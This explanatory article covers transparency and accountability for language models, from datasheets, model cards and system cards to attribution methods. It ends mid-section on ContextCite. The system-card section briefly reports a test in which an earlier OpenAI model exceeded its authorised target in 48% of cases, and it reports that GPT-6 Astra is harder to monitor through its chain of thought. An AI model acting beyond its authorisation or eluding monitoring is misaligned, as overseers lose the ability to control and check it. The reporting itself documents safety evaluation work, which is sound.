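# Transparency in language generation: documents, explanations and accountability

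## Transparency, explanation and accountability in text generation

Transparency in language generation concerns what people can find out about large language models, which are computer programs that write text. These models draft letters, answer questions and write software, and most people who rely on the results had no part in building the models. Attempts to inform those people take two main forms. Developers publish documents about the data, the model and the finished product, and researchers develop ways to explain why a model produced a particular text. How much people can learn from either depends on how a model generates text.

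### One token at a time

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the process with the simplest rule, which always picks the most probable token. Other rules pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different texts.

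Call the prompt *x* and the output *y*, with $y_t$ for its *t*-th token and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose a model drafting a hospital letter has written "continue" and then generates "aspirin", "75" and "mg", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 (the figures are invented). Together, the three tokens have a probability of 0.27, and their natural log probabilities add up to about −1.31. The patient's real prescription affects this calculation only through the notes in *x* and what the model has learned about following notes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states, in a remark about grammar, that high probability means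 "typical, not correct". The same applies to doses.

Developers arrive at these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, they start from a network with random parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) and adjust them over a vast collection of documents. The objective, given in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), is to minimise the negative of the sum above, averaged over the documents, with each document as *y* and no prompt. The result is a foundation model, a general predictor of text that others can adapt to many tasks. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters further on specialised data, and a common variety, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for outputs that people prefer. With retrieval, the parameters stay the same, but the application searches a set of documents and adds what it finds to *x*, alongside the user's request and any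 standing instructions from the company that built the product.

An odd sentence in a generated letter may come from the pretraining corpus, the preferences of the people who rated outputs, a retrieved note, an instruction or random sampling. Separate organisations often hold the records on each of these, and perhaps none of them could reconstruct the whole process.

### Four terms

Transparency means giving a particular audience the information it needs to understand a model or product well enough for its purpose. This is close to the definition in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023), which adds that the field has never agreed on one. The audience matters because a full list of training corpora may help an auditor but not a patient. The paper also distinguishes a functional understanding of what a system can do and where it fails from a mechanistic understanding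 of how it arrives at its output. Documents mostly support functional understanding, while explanations mostly support mechanistic understanding.

An explanation is an answer to a "why" question, usually about one output. According to Liao and Wortman Vaughan, it should at least be faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person who receives it and useful for that person's goal. An explanation can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a doctor may understand a fluent explanation and even find it helpful when it has nothing to do with the computation that produced the text.

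Readers may trust a model whether or not it deserves their trust. Technology companies have often embraced transparency as a way to build trust, but Liao and Wortman Vaughan want it to produce *appropriate* trust, which rises when a system is trustworthy and falls when it is not. On that view, a document does not succeed just by making readers more confident, and it may do harm if it leads them to accept wrong outputs (overreliance).

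Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a journalist. Usually the actor first informs the forum, then the two debate, and finally the forum judges. Scholars disagree about whether sanctions belong in the definition. Bovens includes the *possibility* of sanctions because he thinks that without it the actor is only giving non-committal information. He prefers the word "consequences", which also covers bad publicity and measures taken by other bodies. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still expose a failure that parliament then acts on.

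Transparency alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because it need not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A developer that posts a long safety report on its website has informed the public, but it is not accountable if nobody can compel it to answer follow-up questions and it faces no consequences for bad answers. Accountability can also exist without public transparency, as when a regulator with the power to fine reviews confidential files. Bovens wrote about European public institutions, whose duties to report often come from statute. His definition extends fairly easily to private developers, because it allows for informal and even self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits. However, it leaves open how much a self-imposed obligation is worth once it becomes inconvenient.

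### A roadmap that starts from the audience

Liao and Wortman Vaughan, both at Microsoft Research, consider people and their goals before techniques. Developers need to find a model's faults and decide whether it is ready for release. Companies that build on the model need to decide whether to use it, for what, and how to adapt it. End users need to steer the product and judge how far to rely on it. People affected by an output, including those who never used the system, need to know what recourse they have. Policymakers and auditors need enough information to oversee everyone else. A transparency method succeeds if it helps the person reach their goal, and someone who generates a poem for fun may need hardly any transparency.

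The roadmap then sorts existing practice into four approaches. The first is model reporting, which includes documents such as model cards that set out a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Liao and Wortman Vaughan would extend it to interactive tools that let people try their own inputs, because no one writing a document can foresee every later use. The second is publishing evaluation results, which both developers and outsiders can do. The level of the test matters because a score for the pretrained model may reveal little about the adapted model, and scores for either may not predict how well people will do with the finished product.

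According to the roadmap, explanations either expose a model's inner workings or approximate them afterwards, for instance by scoring how much each input word contributed. The remaining approach is communicating uncertainty. The formula above already gives a probability for every token, but this measures the model's confidence in a wording. When a correct answer has several synonyms, the probability is split among them, and the model looks unsure even though it is right. In a study by Liao, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 30 programmers used a code-completion tool. Highlighting the lowest-probability tokens helped them little, whereas highlighting the tokens that a separate model predicted they would edit helped them work more efficiently. Liao and Wortman Vaughan call the study exploratory, and it covers one kind of task, but it shows that token probability, though readily available, is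 not always a useful measure.

The roadmap is a research agenda made up mostly of questions. It also warns that information people cannot understand or act on may give them a false sense of control, and that an organisation can use disclosure to shift responsibility onto users ("we told you it makes mistakes"). The two researchers look to policy, regulation and external audits to hold developers to account.

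### Why text is harder than labels

A program that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture" has two possible outputs, so testers can count its errors against known answers and report them by age or sex. A text generator with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens, and most requests have many acceptable outputs. Evaluators have to compare the output with a reference text, which is only one acceptable version, or pay people to rate it, and raters may weigh accuracy, relevance and fluency differently. Generated text is also harder to explain. An explanation of the X-ray result has to show which features of the image led to one label, but every token in a hundred-word letter had its own set of alternatives.

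No one can list all the uses of a language model in advance, either. Developers offer the same model for summarising, translating, programming and conversation, and even they cannot fully anticipate what it will do with an input until they try it. The "intended use" entry of a model card is informative for a fracture detector, but for a language model it contains only broad terms like "summarization". Providers often add sample prompts and responses, but Liao and Wortman Vaughan point out that hand-picked samples can mislead.

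The supply chain adds another difficulty. A company often builds its product on another company's model, which it can access only through a programming interface. It may fine-tune the model, add instructions, connect it to a search engine and filter its output, and a change to any of these parts can alter the product's behaviour. The developer also updates the underlying model, often without publishing the details, so test results from the spring may not apply to the system people use in the autumn. Secrecy and the rush to release make these problems worse. Law could change the incentives behind both, but the size of the output space would remain.

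### A hospital and its discharge letters

A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' stays for their discharge letters. The family doctor who takes over needs the diagnosis, the treatment and the plan for follow-up, but hospital doctors have little time to write them down. The company that supplies the hospital's record system sends the clinical notes to a developer's model, which returns a draft, and a hospital doctor corrects and signs it.

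University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands has a system that drafts discharge summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 292 hospital stays from April 2025. Epic, which supplies the hospital's records software, provided the tool, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. The hospital's researchers could not choose or replace the model, and Epic's exact prompt is a trade secret. Eight clinicians rated the drafts beside the doctors' versions without knowing which was which. Total scores did not differ. The model's drafts were more concise but less complete, and both reviewers of a pair trusted the draft in 85.3% of cases, compared with 95.5% for the doctors' texts. Twenty drafts scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness; ten of these lacked the clinical course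 and nine lacked the management plan.

No rater reported an invented fact, but the raters did not have the full patient records and could have missed a plausible invention. Family doctors read such letters with the same limitation. In a pilot at Stanford with a different model, attending physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and flagged omissions in 25% of them, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented content) in 2%, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. They still judged 88% of the drafts to have no potential for harm. Some errors are simple. In Ganzinger and colleagues' *Automated generation of discharge summaries* (2025), a third of 25 German letters gave the wrong age for the patient, although the model had both the date of birth and the date of discharge.

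Before buying the product and after every update, the hospital needs to know which model it uses, how it performs on letters in the hospital's own language and departments, where the patients' data go, and what the supplier has instructed the model to leave out. Epic's prompt steers the model away from routine or non-critical details, so outsiders who cannot read its wording may be unable to tell whether a missing item is a malfunction or a policy.

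Average scores are of little use to a doctor reviewing a single draft. She needs to know which note supports each statement and what information in the record the draft omits. Linking each sentence to its source helps her check the statements but doesn't reveal omissions, which were the most common fault reported in the Stanford feedback.

The patient needs to know that a model drafted the letter, that a doctor checked it, and whom to ask for a correction.

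A regulator needs test results, reports of failures and a record of who decided what, as well as the legal authority to ask for them. That authority is not always certain. Mehri and colleagues state that the Groningen tool is not a medical device under European rules, because it supports documentation and makes no diagnostic or treatment decisions. In the United States, health-software developers had to supply details of their predictive decision-support tools, a requirement that the California Attorney General (2026) compared to a nutrition label in a February letter. The Attorney General was responding to a federal proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, to remove the requirement.

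If a letter omits a drug and the patient comes to harm, the forum faces what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. OpenAI built the Groningen model, Microsoft's service ran it, Epic selected it and wrote the prompt, the hospital switched it on, and in routine use a doctor must review and edit the text. Bovens's own example of individual accountability is a physician before a disciplinary tribunal. That tribunal, the oldest and clearest forum in this chain, can hold the doctor to account, but the doctor is probably the person least able to explain why the model left the drug out.

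People who want to repair this disagree about where to start:

- Advocates of standard documents hold that a fixed set of questions about data, models and products makes developers write down what they know and lets buyers compare.
- Advocates of attribution, the practice of crediting an output to parts of the prompt, retrieved sources or training data, hold that readers judge a text best when they can see where it came from.
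- Researchers who examine the model itself hold that its confidence, its written reasoning or its internal computation can show why it produced an output and when to doubt it.
- Proponents of outside verification hold that a developer's account of its own model deserves belief only after an independent party with enough access has checked it.
- Defenders of limits on disclosure hold that some details help attackers, expose private data or give away trade secrets, and that developers should keep these back or show them only to selected bodies.

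## The case for standard documents about data, models and systems

An engineer who buys a capacitor gets a datasheet with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In 2018 there was no such standard for datasets or trained models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed similar documents for datasets, because a fault in a dataset can spread through a whole machine-learning system, much as a faulty capacitor can upset a circuit. The paper's examples include three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. They were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to 33% of darker-skinned women. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) points out that such errors came to light only after companies had put their models to use. When a model came with documentation, it contained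 very little about how well the model worked.

A fixed set of questions prompts developers to address what they might otherwise overlook. A developer who writes a free-form report on a discharge-letter tool can leave out translated letters because she never thought to test them. If the form has a space for results by group, she has to run the test or leave a visible gap. A hospital can also compare two tools more easily because the same entries appear in the same places. If a letter later omits a drug, the hospital, a court or a regulator (the "forum", in Bovens's terms) can question the developer about a dated statement of what she had tested and recommended.

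### Whose language is in the data

Bender and Friedman (2018) designed the format in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* for collections of speech and writing. They worried about systems that learn from one population and then serve another. Speech recognisers, for example, work better for people who resemble the speakers in the training data. In another case, a program that judged the sentiment of restaurant reviews gave Mexican restaurants lower scores because its training text associated the word "Mexican" with negative words. In surveys of two conferences, between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English.

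In a full data statement, a dataset's creators first explain which texts they chose and why, so that users can judge what other texts a system trained on them might handle. They identify the language variety with a standard code and a description, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto. They describe the speakers (including writers) by age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, because vocabulary and grammar vary with all of these. They also record how many speakers there were and whether any had disordered speech. They give similar details about the annotators who labelled the data, because annotators' backgrounds affect how they read it.

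The speech situation covers time and place, whether people spoke or wrote, whether they edited their words, and whom they were addressing. The audience matters because a model that has learned from clinical notes, which doctors write quickly for other doctors, may do badly at a letter for a patient. The remaining fields cover genre and topic, the quality of any recordings, and anything else relevant. An appendix holds the data statements of older datasets that went into the new one. Papers that reuse a dataset need only a summary of 60 to 100 words and a pointer to the full version.

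Bender and Friedman tried the format on a set of hate-speech labels for about 19,000 tweets. The curators took their first search terms from feminist Facebook groups and, for part of the work, chose expert annotators based on their attitudes to intersectional feminism. A company that wants to moderate comments with these labels may or may not approve of these choices, but they affect which tweets got the label, and nobody could work them out from the tweets alone.

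Some of this information doesn't exist for text from the web, and some would expose people in small groups. Bender and Friedman would have a dataset's creators state that it is missing, which is more informative than leaving it out without comment. After a workshop in 2020, Tech Policy Lab (2021) published a second version of the schema with a guide and best practices.

### Datasheets and the wording of questions

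Gebru and colleagues wrote questions for documenting datasets of any kind, in seven groups that follow the stages of a dataset's life. They want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, because some problems are hard to fix later. For example, a team cannot easily ask people for consent if it has no way to reach them.

The motivation questions cover why the creators made the dataset, for whom, and who funded it. The composition questions cover what each item is, how many there are, whether the items are a sample and of what, which subpopulations appear, and whether anyone could identify individuals. Users need the information on composition to judge whether the data suit their task, and much of it is also relevant to data protection law. The collection questions cover how and when the creators obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people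 concerned knew, consented and could later withdraw consent.

Preprocessing comes next. If a team has reduced every document to a bag of words, nobody can use the result to study word order, so the team should record the change and whether it kept the originals. Under uses, the creators list what people have already done with the data and which tasks they should not use it for. Distribution covers licences, fees and export controls. Maintenance covers who looks after the dataset, how they announce corrections and what happens to old versions.

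Over roughly a year, Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. They rewrote questions that invited a yes or no. Teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in a separate section, so the researchers moved each question to the stage where the issue arises. After feedback from lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for the relevant facts, which an engineer can supply without making a legal judgement. They oppose generating datasheets automatically because they want a dataset's creators to think through the questions themselves.

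Writing a datasheet takes time, and a frank one may expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. Gebru and colleagues believe the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and note that dataset creators may spend less time answering one-off questions. They don't claim that a datasheet proves what a dataset contains.

Later writers have tried to strengthen the format. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require every training dataset to have a datasheet before it enters a registry. *AI Data Development* (2025) scores the answers, giving a dataset 1 for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. Scores make datasets easy to compare, but a purpose that is stated clearly but falsely would also score 1. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) adds only a few security questions, arguing that the existing questions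 already cover part of the subject.

### Data Cards and what their authors discovered

In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) treated documentation as a product with readers. Over 24 months at Google, they worked with 12 teams to write 22 cards. Participants in their studies complained that transparency documents were opaque. Thirty experts could easily name examples of bad documentation but could not name an exemplary one.

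A Data Card consists of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer. The template covers 31 themes, many of them familiar from datasheets, and its main innovation is to give each theme questions at different depths. For sensitive personal attributes, a "telescope" question establishes whether the dataset contains any. A "periscope" question draws out details, such as whether the team collected each attribute on purpose or whether someone could infer it. A "microscope" question covers why the attributes are there and how they might affect use of the data. Pushkarna and colleagues found that telescope questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful. Microscope questions were the hardest, because people had to explain things they had never written down, but they helped both creators and readers assess risks.

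A team can find questions that the template lacks by following a topic, such as consent, through the stages of a dataset's life. The acronym for these stages is OFTEn, which stands for origins, factuals (the basic statistics), transformations, experience (what happens in use) and an example, or "n=1".

Two of the cards provide some evidence that filling in a form can help developers learn about their data. One team had labelled 100,000 boxes around people in 30,000 images with each person's apparent age range. The card showed that nearly 40% of these labels were "unknown". Internal reviewers couldn't tell whether that was acceptable and asked how annotators had decided. The cause turned out to be the size of the boxes, 30% of which covered less than 1% of the image. The team added new charts and a section on box sizes. Another team was preparing biographies from Wikipedia to test how translation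 systems handle gender. Writing the card took about 20 hours and led the team to rethink parts of the design. In discussions around the card, experts pointed out that gender was hard to determine from the data, and the team settled on a definition based on gendered words in the text.

The format's designers reported these two cases themselves, and they call the evidence qualitative and anecdotal. They also saw the method fail when some teams copied a finished card for a similar dataset, errors included, or wrote "N/A" when they were unsure. The designers responded by having reviewers rate each card on accountability, usefulness, quality, likely consequences and risk. Both successful teams wrote their cards after finishing the dataset, which made the work feel heavier. Pushkarna and colleagues recommend writing the card while creating the dataset.

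### The nine sections of a model card

A model can be poor even if its dataset is sound, so Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- or two-page record for the trained model. The table lists the record's nine sections, with example entries for an invented tool that drafts discharge letters and can translate them for a family doctor who reads another language.

| Section | What the developer enters | Entry for the letter tool |
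|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Version 2.1, March 2026; a language model with fine-tuning on discharge letters; an address for error reports |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind; uses to avoid | Drafts for a hospital doctor to correct and sign; not for choosing treatment |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Language, department, patient's age, number of drugs; tests cover language only |
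| Metrics | Measures of performance, the reasons for them, and their uncertainty | Share of letters with at least one error that a doctor must correct; 95% intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test sets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | 1,000 letters: 800 ordinary, 200 translated |
| Training data | The same details if possible, otherwise at least the mix of groups | Letters from four hospitals; 3% translated |
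| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | 4% overall; 2% ordinary; 12% translated |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, risks and remedies | Health data; a missing drug can injure a patient; a doctor signs every letter |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the tests and advice to users | No letters from children's wards; test locally before using translation |

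In the factors section, the developer lists everything that might matter and, separately, everything it tested, and has to explain any difference between the two lists. In the example, a hospital learns from this section that the number of drugs may affect accuracy and that nobody has tested whether it does.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Many of the older men it classified as smiling were not, and among men as a whole it missed many real smiles. They concluded that the program might suit an app that looks for "fun moments" but might be unsuitable for an audience of mixed ages. Their other card covers two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. They tested both on artificial sentences with different identity terms in the same slot. The first version did badly on sentences containing "gay",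 "lesbian" or "homosexual", a problem users had already noticed. The fifth version performed much more evenly across the terms. Mitchell and colleagues think that a card at every release might have helped the developers find the problem sooner.

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to help people affected by a model, including those seeking a remedy for harm. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better. Pushkarna and colleagues accept a similar limit for Data Cards, which they intend for readers with access to technical expertise. A patient would probably learn little from the table above except that a doctor signs every letter.

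### What an error rate of 4% hides

The overall figure for the letter tool is an average. If $w_g$ is the share of test letters in group $g$ and $e_g$ is the error rate in that group, then

$$\sum_g w_g e_g = 0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 12\% = 4\%$$

The test found errors in 24 of the 200 translated letters and 16 of the 800 ordinary ones, so a translated letter was six times as likely to be wrong. A hospital that saw only the overall error rate of 4% would have no reason to treat translated letters differently. With the breakdown, it can buy the tool and switch off translation, or have a doctor who reads both languages check every translated draft.

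The overall figure weights the group error rates by the mix of letters in the developer's test set, and each hospital has its own mix. If the group rates hold for its patients, a hospital that never translates letters can expect errors in about 2% of them, while one near a border that translates half can expect 7%. A rival tool that makes errors in 5% of both translated and untranslated letters would look worse on the overall figure. But it would be the better choice for a hospital that translates more than 30% of its letters, because at 30% the first tool's error rate is also 5% (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5). The strongest argument for a standard breakdown is that two buyers with the same two cards may be right to choose different products, and neither could tell which to choose from the averages alone.

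Smaller groups give less certain results, which is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals. With 24 errors in 200 translated psychiatric letters, a simple 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 16.5%. For ordinary letters it runs from about 1% to 3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the test set had contained only ten psychiatric letters and one had an error, the 10% error rate would be a very unreliable estimate.

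Combinations of factors can matter more than any single factor. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so there was no job for a Black woman.

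The hospital could miss a problem in the same way. Suppose that 50 of the 200 translated letters concern patients on ten or more drugs, and that these letters contain 18 of the 24 errors. Their error rate is 36%, compared with 4% for the other 150. The main problem would then be translating long drug lists, and having a pharmacist check those lists might do more good than having a second reader check every translation.

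The choice of metric can also hide important differences between errors. Mitchell and colleagues note that people who run a surveillance system care most about the suspects it misses, while the people under surveillance care about false alarms. They recommend reporting every type of error and explaining which ones the developer tried hardest to avoid. A letter that gives the wrong age and a letter that omits the patient's blood thinner each count as one error in the table. A hospital should ask for separate counts of omissions, inaccuracies and inventions, and perhaps a measure of severity.

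### When a model has no fixed use

All of this works because the letter tool does one task. The foundation model underneath it does many, so several sections of its card lose their meaning. Intended use becomes a broad label, which Mitchell and colleagues allow. The relevant factors depend on the task, since a patient's age may affect a discharge letter but is irrelevant when the model writes software. Evaluation data should represent typical use, which a foundation model doesn't have. Decision thresholds, which turn a score into a yes or no, don't apply to a paragraph of prose.

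The overall error rate is the measure most affected when a model has no specified use, because the use determines what counts as an error and what weights to apply. A developer can publish scores on many separate tests, but any average of them reflects the developer's choice of tests.

The developer can still give the version, date, licence and contact, describe the training data, list known faults and warn against particular uses. The company that builds the letter tool knows the job, the users and the languages, so it can fill in the rest, which requires a document about the finished service.

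### IBM's FactSheets

Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) proposed a standard document for AI services in *FactSheets*. They borrowed the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that its product meets a standard and supplies the evidence. A service may combine several models, for instance one that recognises speech, one that translates it and one that reads the result aloud. Documenting each component separately is not enough, because safe components can combine into an unsafe service, and careful design can make a safe service from unsafe components.

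The questions fall under five headings. The statement of purpose describes the service, its users and its applications so far. Under basic performance, the supplier reports its tests, whether anyone else has tested the service, and how an outsider could check the results. Safety covers unintended harm from bias, outputs that users cannot interpret, and loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data. Security covers deliberate attacks and the protection of users' data. Under lineage, the supplier records which data and which version of each model it used, so that an auditor can establish what was running on a given day, for example when investigating why a letter omitted a drug.

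Arnold and colleagues show how much plain answers can reveal, using a FactSheet for a fictitious company that verifies fingerprints. The service's equal error rate, the point at which false matches and false rejections are equally common, is 3.7%. The supplier admits that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour, that it offers no redress, that no third party has tested it, and that training data from the internet received no further checks. The supplier looked for bias by testing the service on its own employees and other office workers in the building. From these answers, a builder who wants to control access to a construction site could rule the product out in a few minutes.

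In the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones pay only an average price, so sellers of good products leave. Arnold and colleagues think FactSheets could prevent this. They would make the sheets voluntary at first and expect competition to turn them into a de facto requirement, like the Energy Star label on appliances. Outside certification might follow where the stakes are highest, as it has for children's toys in the United States. They would not let suppliers choose the metrics and test conditions, because suppliers could pick flattering ones.

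The same pressure is supposed to work along the supply chain. A company that builds a service from other firms' models needs information from those firms for its own FactSheet, and it can demand this information as a retailer makes demands of its suppliers. The discharge-letter tool in Groningen suggests that this may be hard for a single customer, since the hospital could neither replace the model nor see the exact prompt. A FactSheet would not necessarily have helped, because "Proprietary" is a valid answer to some of its questions, but it would at least have recorded the refusal.

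### From model card to system card

Developers of foundation models now publish reports with major releases, like the "system card" OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. While a model card helps a buyer decide whether a model suits a task, a system card mainly describes the dangers the developer tested for and explains why it considers the release acceptable with the safeguards in place. The reports have also grown longer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, mentions having to read 244 pages about that model six weeks after its predecessor's release.

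Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, shows what documenting a system adds to documenting a model. The two products use the same model, but Fable, which is for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. A card about the model alone would have to describe both products in the same way, although people can do different things with them.

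Anthropic's cards follow a fairly stable plan. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February, begins with tests of capability in programming, long documents, office work such as financial analysis, and agentic tasks, in which the model carries out many steps with software tools. The safety tests cover safeguards against misuse, users' wellbeing, the model's honesty and its conduct in agentic work. An alignment assessment then examines whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

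Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a separate group of tests for severe risks: chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and serious harm from a model that acts against its developers' intentions. The company runs these tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing such risks. It concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves the developer some work, but a reader who wants the full reasoning has to go back to the earlier card.

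The autumn's other major card, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, begins with a safety overview of the launch, which the company also posted separately on 3 September (OpenAI, 2026). Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

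On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI also published an unfavourable result. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company disclosed in its safety overview that Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. This disclosure supports the case for system cards, because a company could easily have left the result out if there were no expectation of reporting on the subject.

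For the hospital, though, a system card is a poor substitute for the breakdown in the table. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks matter to governments and security specialists, and scores for financial analysis matter to banks, but neither gives the hospital an error rate for translated discharge letters. The hospital has to get that from the tool's supplier or measure it itself.

System cards are somewhat better records. OpenAI revised the Astra card on 22 September to note updates to some of its alignment tests, and a week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) corrects a statement about how Claude Opus 4.5 was trained on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. Anthropic had originally reported using only the public training set from this collection, but the training data had also included the public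 test puzzles. The company also replaced its scores on the public test set with scores that the ARC Foundation, an outside body, had reported for a semi-private set. These scores are better evidence because Anthropic had not trained the model on that set.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records another correction in a changelog entry of 10 February, which narrowed a promise covering "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". The company explained that it was restoring the wording of its commitment in the Opus 4.5 card, and anyone can check this explanation against the older document.

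Arnold and colleagues wanted a stricter rule, under which suppliers could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any. A company can remove results from its own web page, and its changelog shows only the changes it chose to log. Mitchell and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a model card's accuracy depends on its creators' integrity. They doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and recommended using model cards alongside other tools, such as third-party audits.

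## The case for tracing an output to its prompt, sources and training data

Even an accurate model card reports averages, but a doctor checking a draft discharge letter wants to know whether this patient should continue aspirin. Advocates of attribution would show her the note that supports the draft's statement about aspirin. If she can read the dose in the cardiologist's letter, she doesn't have to trust the developer, the supplier or the model. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, call this property verifiability, a term they took from Wikipedia, whose policy requires sources to fully support each statement. They want a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not know what others find obvious.

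Tracing where a sentence came from can mean looking for text that supports it (corroborative attribution) or text that caused the model to write it (contributive attribution). *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) shows why the difference matters. Suppose a note says to stop aspirin before surgery, but the model misreads it and writes "continue aspirin". A corroborative method finds nothing, because nothing in the record supports the sentence. A contributive method should point to the misread note, which the doctor needs to see. A model can also write a correct sentence from what it learned in pretraining, and a later search can turn up a note that supports the sentence but had no part in producing it.

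### Gradients and deletions

Researchers measure how much each part of a prompt contributed to an output by checking how the output's probability changes when they change that part. Retrieved text counts as part of the prompt.

The way to trace an output to its prompt that takes the least computation is to compute gradients. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output's probability changes when those numbers change slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for the whole prompt. A large gradient means the output is sensitive to that token. However, these slight numerical changes don't correspond to any edit someone could make to a word such as "aspirin" in a real letter.

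Deleting a source is easier to interpret. Suppose a model has summarised several letters about a patient, and the summary has a probability of 0.60 with all the letters in the prompt. (Whole summaries really have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) Without letter B the probability of the same summary is 0.15, and without letter A it is 0.57. The drops in log probability are

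$$\log 0.60 - \log 0.15 \approx 1.39 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log 0.60 - \log 0.57 \approx 0.05$$

The summary depends heavily on letter B and hardly at all on letter A. To test this, the program gives the model the old summary token by token and records the probability of each token, instead of having the model write a new summary. The test measures the drop in logarithms, so it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and a fall from 0.0060 to 0.0015 also counts as 1.39.

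The same method works for a single sentence if the program keeps the preceding text fixed and computes only that sentence's probability. But if the summary mentions aspirin in its first line, the model can copy the name from there when it writes the fifth line, so the method may give the letters little credit for the second mention.

### ContextCite's random removals

Testing every source on its own takes one run of the model per source, which is slow for a long record divided into sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to need fewer runs. The program removes a random selection of sources, with each source as likely to stay as to go, and records the probability of the original output. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a simple formula that predicts the probability from the list of sources that stayed:

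$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_dv_d$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source *i* was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the weight $w_i$ is that source's attribution score. The left-hand side uses the log-odds of the output instead of its probability because a sum of weights can take any value, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1.

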